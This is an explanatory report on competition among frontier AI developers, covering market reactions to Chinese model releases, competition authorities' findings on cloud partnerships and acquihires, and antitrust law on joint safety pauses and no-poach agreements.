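A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so a 17% fall doesn't mean they expected Nvidia to sell 17% fewer chips. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the required return minus the growth rate. If investors require a 9% annual return and expect profits to grow by 6% a year forever, cutting the growth rate to 5.4% lowers the price by 17%. Investors could also have expected Nvidia to sell the same number of chips at lower prices.

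Demand for chips kept growing after R1. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, weekly use grew about 110-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. The share of that use going to closed models from the four largest American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models still grew almost fortyfold. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption. If a task needs a tenth of the compute, total demand rises as long as people run more than ten times as many tasks. But the figures don't show that R1 caused the growth, and Nvidia might have sold even more without it.

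Within days of K3's release, Moonshot itself ran short of compute and had to stop accepting new subscribers. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and topped a widely used model ranking. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back finished models to release in response to strong rival releases, though there is no public evidence of this. If they do, a newcomer leads them to release models sooner without making anyone train faster.

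These entrants may also have trained their models on the outputs of American rivals' models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. Taboga doubts that copying answers is enough for long tasks, because a model trained that way doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic sped up China's AI progress through distillation is therefore plausible, but nobody knows by how much.

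### What a few days of share prices can show

Taboga presents the price changes as descriptions, not estimates of what the releases caused. Both periods were in earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also marking down chip companies for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it, so the releases' actual effect could be larger or smaller than the price falls.

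The choice of dates also affects the figures. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but the January figures cover one day of trading, from the close on Friday the 24th to the close on Monday the 27th. The July figures cover two. Taboga chose the January day because market commentary identified it as the reaction, and a period chosen because prices moved in it will naturally contain a large move.

The table gives fairly good evidence that R1 alarmed chip investors and almost none that K3 did. Nvidia's shares often move by 2 or 3% in a day, so the 17% fall after R1 needs a special explanation, but the 4.6% fall over two days after K3 hardly does. Nvidia also fell slightly less than the semiconductor index in July.

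The comparison between developers is weaker still, because Zhipu AI and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025. If they had been, their shares might have fallen just as far after R1. The closest substitutes for OpenAI and Anthropic shares in July 2026 were futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. These fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively, but they were thinly traded, so their prices are unreliable.

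### Causes when demand was already rising

Demand for chips, power and researchers grew throughout these years, so some prices would have risen anyway. A simple comparison of prices before and after a developer entered would therefore overstate its effect. Growing supply can make the same comparison understate the effect, as when chip rents fell while xAI was buying.

The cases are more reliable about individual transactions than about prices. They document 12,000 chips that went to X before Tesla and about 20 people who left OpenAI for Meta. They also show the order of some events, such as Meta's offers and OpenAI's bonuses. But none of them measures how much one more developer added to the industry-wide price of compute or staff.

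A better test would compare people or products that a newcomer wanted with similar ones that it didn't. For example, if OpenAI's payroll records showed that pay rose faster after June 2025 for the specialists Meta was recruiting than for equally senior colleagues in other fields, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of Meta's effect on pay. The estimate would be too low if OpenAI also raised the other colleagues' pay to be fair to them.

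Judging Anthropic's effect on safety would require a comparison with an industry without Anthropic, which neither Amodei nor Zarkesh can observe. Amodei's claim about recruits is easier to test because Anthropic knows which practices its recruits mentioned to other companies, and when. If rivals adopted those practices sooner than equally easy ones that no recruit had mentioned, that would be evidence that competition for staff can spread safety practices.

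## Official inquiries: what competition authorities found about access to inputs

Competition authorities can demand documents that outsiders can't see, such as developers' payroll records, notes on recruits, contracts, emails and board papers, so their evidence about inputs is often better than anything researchers can collect. But they collect it to find out whether a deal harms competition. If two frontier developers wanted to merge, officials would ask whether customers would pay more or staff would earn less. Most race models predict that a merger would make a catastrophe less likely, but officials wouldn't normally consider that.

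### What the American investigators obtained

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide the contracts for three partnerships, the reasons for each deal, and any analysis of its effect on competition that senior managers had seen. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The sums below come from press reports and company statements.

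| Partnership | Amount invested | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as payment for computing, which makes building data centres for a young company less risky. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself, and would at least recover its equipment costs. Such partnerships probably lead to some extra data centres being built, which counts against the assumption that the pool of computing stays fixed over several years.

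The documents support the fixed-pool assumption for periods of a few months. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. According to another document, "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who received steep discounts, and this encouraged hoarding. These suppliers were rationing chips instead of raising the price until demand fell.

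Partners also received discounts, some of them significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Google was publicly offering about 56% off some chip rentals for a three-year commitment. FTC staff didn't collect the discounts that other big customers negotiated privately, so the partners may have received the usual terms for buyers of their size.

One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. In at least one partnership, engineers joined the other company's teams and spent most of their time there. One company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A cloud company can learn this way without hiring anyone. All three cloud companies also build models that may compete with their partners' models. FTC staff left open whether the partnerships would concentrate talent in a few firms.

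The cloud companies also learned about their partners' businesses. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the infrastructure that AI would need. This information is valuable because buyers have to order capacity a year or more ahead, and newcomers without a partner have to guess what infrastructure will be needed.

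Some of these findings are out of date. FTC staff worried that exclusive contracts and the work of moving software would tie developers to one supplier. OpenAI was apparently still moving its code to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began. But both OpenAI and Anthropic now rent computing capacity from several suppliers.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they removed names from many of the documents they quoted, so readers can't tell how typical a complaint was. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chairman days later, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism", saying a quick study of three deals couldn't support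 broad conclusions. That is a fair objection to the section's predictions, but the section also contains the companies' own complaints about shortages, which are useful evidence even if the predictions are wrong.

### Five British decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first reported on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, in September 2023. The CMA expressed more concern in its April 2024 update. It described a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and warned that companies controlling important inputs might withhold them from rivals.

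The CMA also looked at five individual deals. It could review a deal only if one company gained at least "material influence" over the other's business, and either that business was large enough or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some British market.

| Deal | Date of decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No power to review: Microsoft's small stake gave it no material influence |
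| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Counted as a merger, but cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No power to review: too little British business |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No power to review: Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No power to review: Microsoft had influence, but had not gained control |

In four of the five cases, the CMA never decided whether the deal harmed competition. In the OpenAI case, it thought Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and it considered whether this had grown into control. OpenAI's falling dependence on Microsoft for compute was one reason to think it hadn't.

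### Cheaper models, scarce inputs

The OECD's policy brief of 24 June 2026 found that the price of using a language model of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The brief also found that the number of developers grew and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. A model typically stayed among the best for its price for only a few months.

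This is good evidence that developers compete for customers, but not that inputs are easy to get. Memory prices rose steeply late in the same period. Models can become cheaper while chips become more expensive if each answer needs much less computing. The OECD expects the risks from concentrated inputs to grow. It recommends that governments make compute, data and skills easier to obtain, and that they monitor partnerships that could shut out rivals.

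The OECD also warns that lower prices per token may not make AI cheaper to use. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need far more tokens than chatbots. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens for the same job, the job costs twice as much even after an 80% price cut.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the start-up that made the Pi chatbot, and put Inflection's chief executive in charge of Microsoft AI. Inflection's investors kept the company. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

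Other large companies made similar deals. The payments below are reported figures, and some cover more than the licence.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive and many of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, his co-founder and some researchers |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and some researchers |
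| Nvidia and the chip designer Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder and other senior staff |

Companies must tell the American authorities in advance about large purchases of shares or assets. A licence that leaves a start-up free to license others generally doesn't count, and neither does hiring people. Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Divide Responsibility Over AI Antitrust Oversight* quoted Jonathan Kanter, then head of competition enforcement at the Department of Justice, as promising to act if a deal took a different form but "the substance is the same".

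European authorities had already begun to look at the substance of such deals. The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because few people in Britain used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and Inflection's models were not strong competition for Microsoft's. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the case in September 2024 after a court ruling limited what national authorities could refer to it. Germany's authority said that hiring a team could fall under merger law, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

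According to press reports, the FTC looked into the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Department of Justice looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. Neither agency announced a decision. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would examine whether companies were using such hires to avoid merger review. The FTC's staff report mentions all three deals as possible signs of competition for talent but makes no finding about them. By the end of 2025, no authority had blocked or reversed a deal of this type.

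Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that lawmakers and enforcers are rewriting the rules on when companies must notify authorities of mergers, and that the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years.

In the few-buyers model, such a deal has the opposite effect to a new developer's entry. A start-up that gives up training large models stops bidding for chips and researchers, which lowers input prices for the remaining developers and leaves staff with one fewer employer to choose from. However, researchers may do more with a large company's compute, and investors may back more start-ups if they know they can recover their money this way. The large company also may not keep the people it hires. Shazeer, for example, left Google for OpenAI two years after Google had paid to bring him back.

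### When slowing down together is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", including most agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause in AI development could look like an agreement to limit output. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who tests models and orders pauses when one fails, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failure still stops another's work. A formal agreement between the developers is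 the riskiest. The features that make a pause credible, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, also help prove that the companies agreed to it.

Developers also can't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because a catastrophe would hurt people who had no part in any sale. Even so, developers would risk years of litigation and, if they lost, damages of three times the harm. Promises from federal officials wouldn't bind state attorneys general. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new private lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to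 slow progress.

Developers that slow down together may also buy less together, which is a problem for the law. In the few-buyers example, if three developers bought compute as one, they would cut their use from 6 units to 4 and push the price down from 8 to 6. Their combined profit would rise from 12 to 16, while sellers would lose 10. Society would lose 4 overall if each unit did 1 of harm to outsiders, but would gain if each unit did more than 3. The developers profit equally in both cases, so their willingness to sign the agreement is not evidence that safety requires it.

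### The argument over an exemption

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the American government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The argument for a waiver is that a developer that stops alone mostly gives up its place to a rival. If all developers want to slow down but none will go first, competition law can block the agreement that would let them slow down together. In race models, too, a common rule has far more effect than one company's restraint.

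According to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson objected that AI companies were asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argued that regulation could keep newcomers out and the exemption would then let incumbents stop competing, a combination he called "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

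Many officials also think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Kanter as saying competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's competition division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver.

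The two sides are partly talking about different things. Exchanging warnings about a dangerous flaw is probably lawful already, and a 2014 policy statement takes the same position on warnings about cybersecurity threats. But Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane's view that developers are allowed to talk is therefore compatible with Felstead's view that they may not be able to promise each other a pause.

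New guidance could settle part of this. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. In the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most joint projects if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed that. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours less regulation, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. Companies can also ask the agencies to review a plan in advance, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. The Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance in the autumn.

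U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their only substantial purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger, for instance by letting a less careful developer catch up.

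The bill would keep the companies' notices secret, so chip suppliers and newcomers might not know that an agreement existed. Only the part about sharing information expressly rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets. In the part about joint delays, the main safeguard is the requirement to prove a safety purpose. FYI's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for a House version, and no action after its introduction in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that contributors were still debating in November whether developers needed special protection at all.

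Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified danger levels, because developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it. Such a law could also cover newcomers, which a private agreement can't do. He considers it the least likely option in the near term.

### Agreements not to hire each other's staff

In 2010 the Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies of promising not to approach one another's employees, and the companies agreed to stop. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit covering about 64,000 workers, or roughly $6,500 each before legal fees. American authorities have warned since 2016 that they may prosecute no-poach agreements as crimes. In 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that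 included a no-poach agreement.

A company may still decide on its own not to recruit from a rival. Two companies working together may also sometimes agree to a narrow limit on hiring that their project needs. For example, developers that lend staff to a joint testing team might promise not to hire each other's testers until the work ends. American courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of such a clause instead of automatically ruling it illegal.

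An agreement among developers not to recruit any of each other's safety staff has some appeal while most hires leave a gap somewhere else. It would keep teams together and, if it also covered universities, stop developers from emptying academic departments. But it would also hold down pay, which would discourage people from training for the work, and make it harder for researchers to leave an employer they considered reckless. Amodei's "race to the top" partly depends on researchers being free to leave.

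The Senate bill doesn't mention hiring. Developers would struggle to use it for a no-hire agreement, because they would have to show that safety was their only substantial purpose when the agreement would also save them money on pay. The agencies' 2026 inquiry does cover labour, and the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* lists "labor collaborations" among the possible subjects for new guidance.
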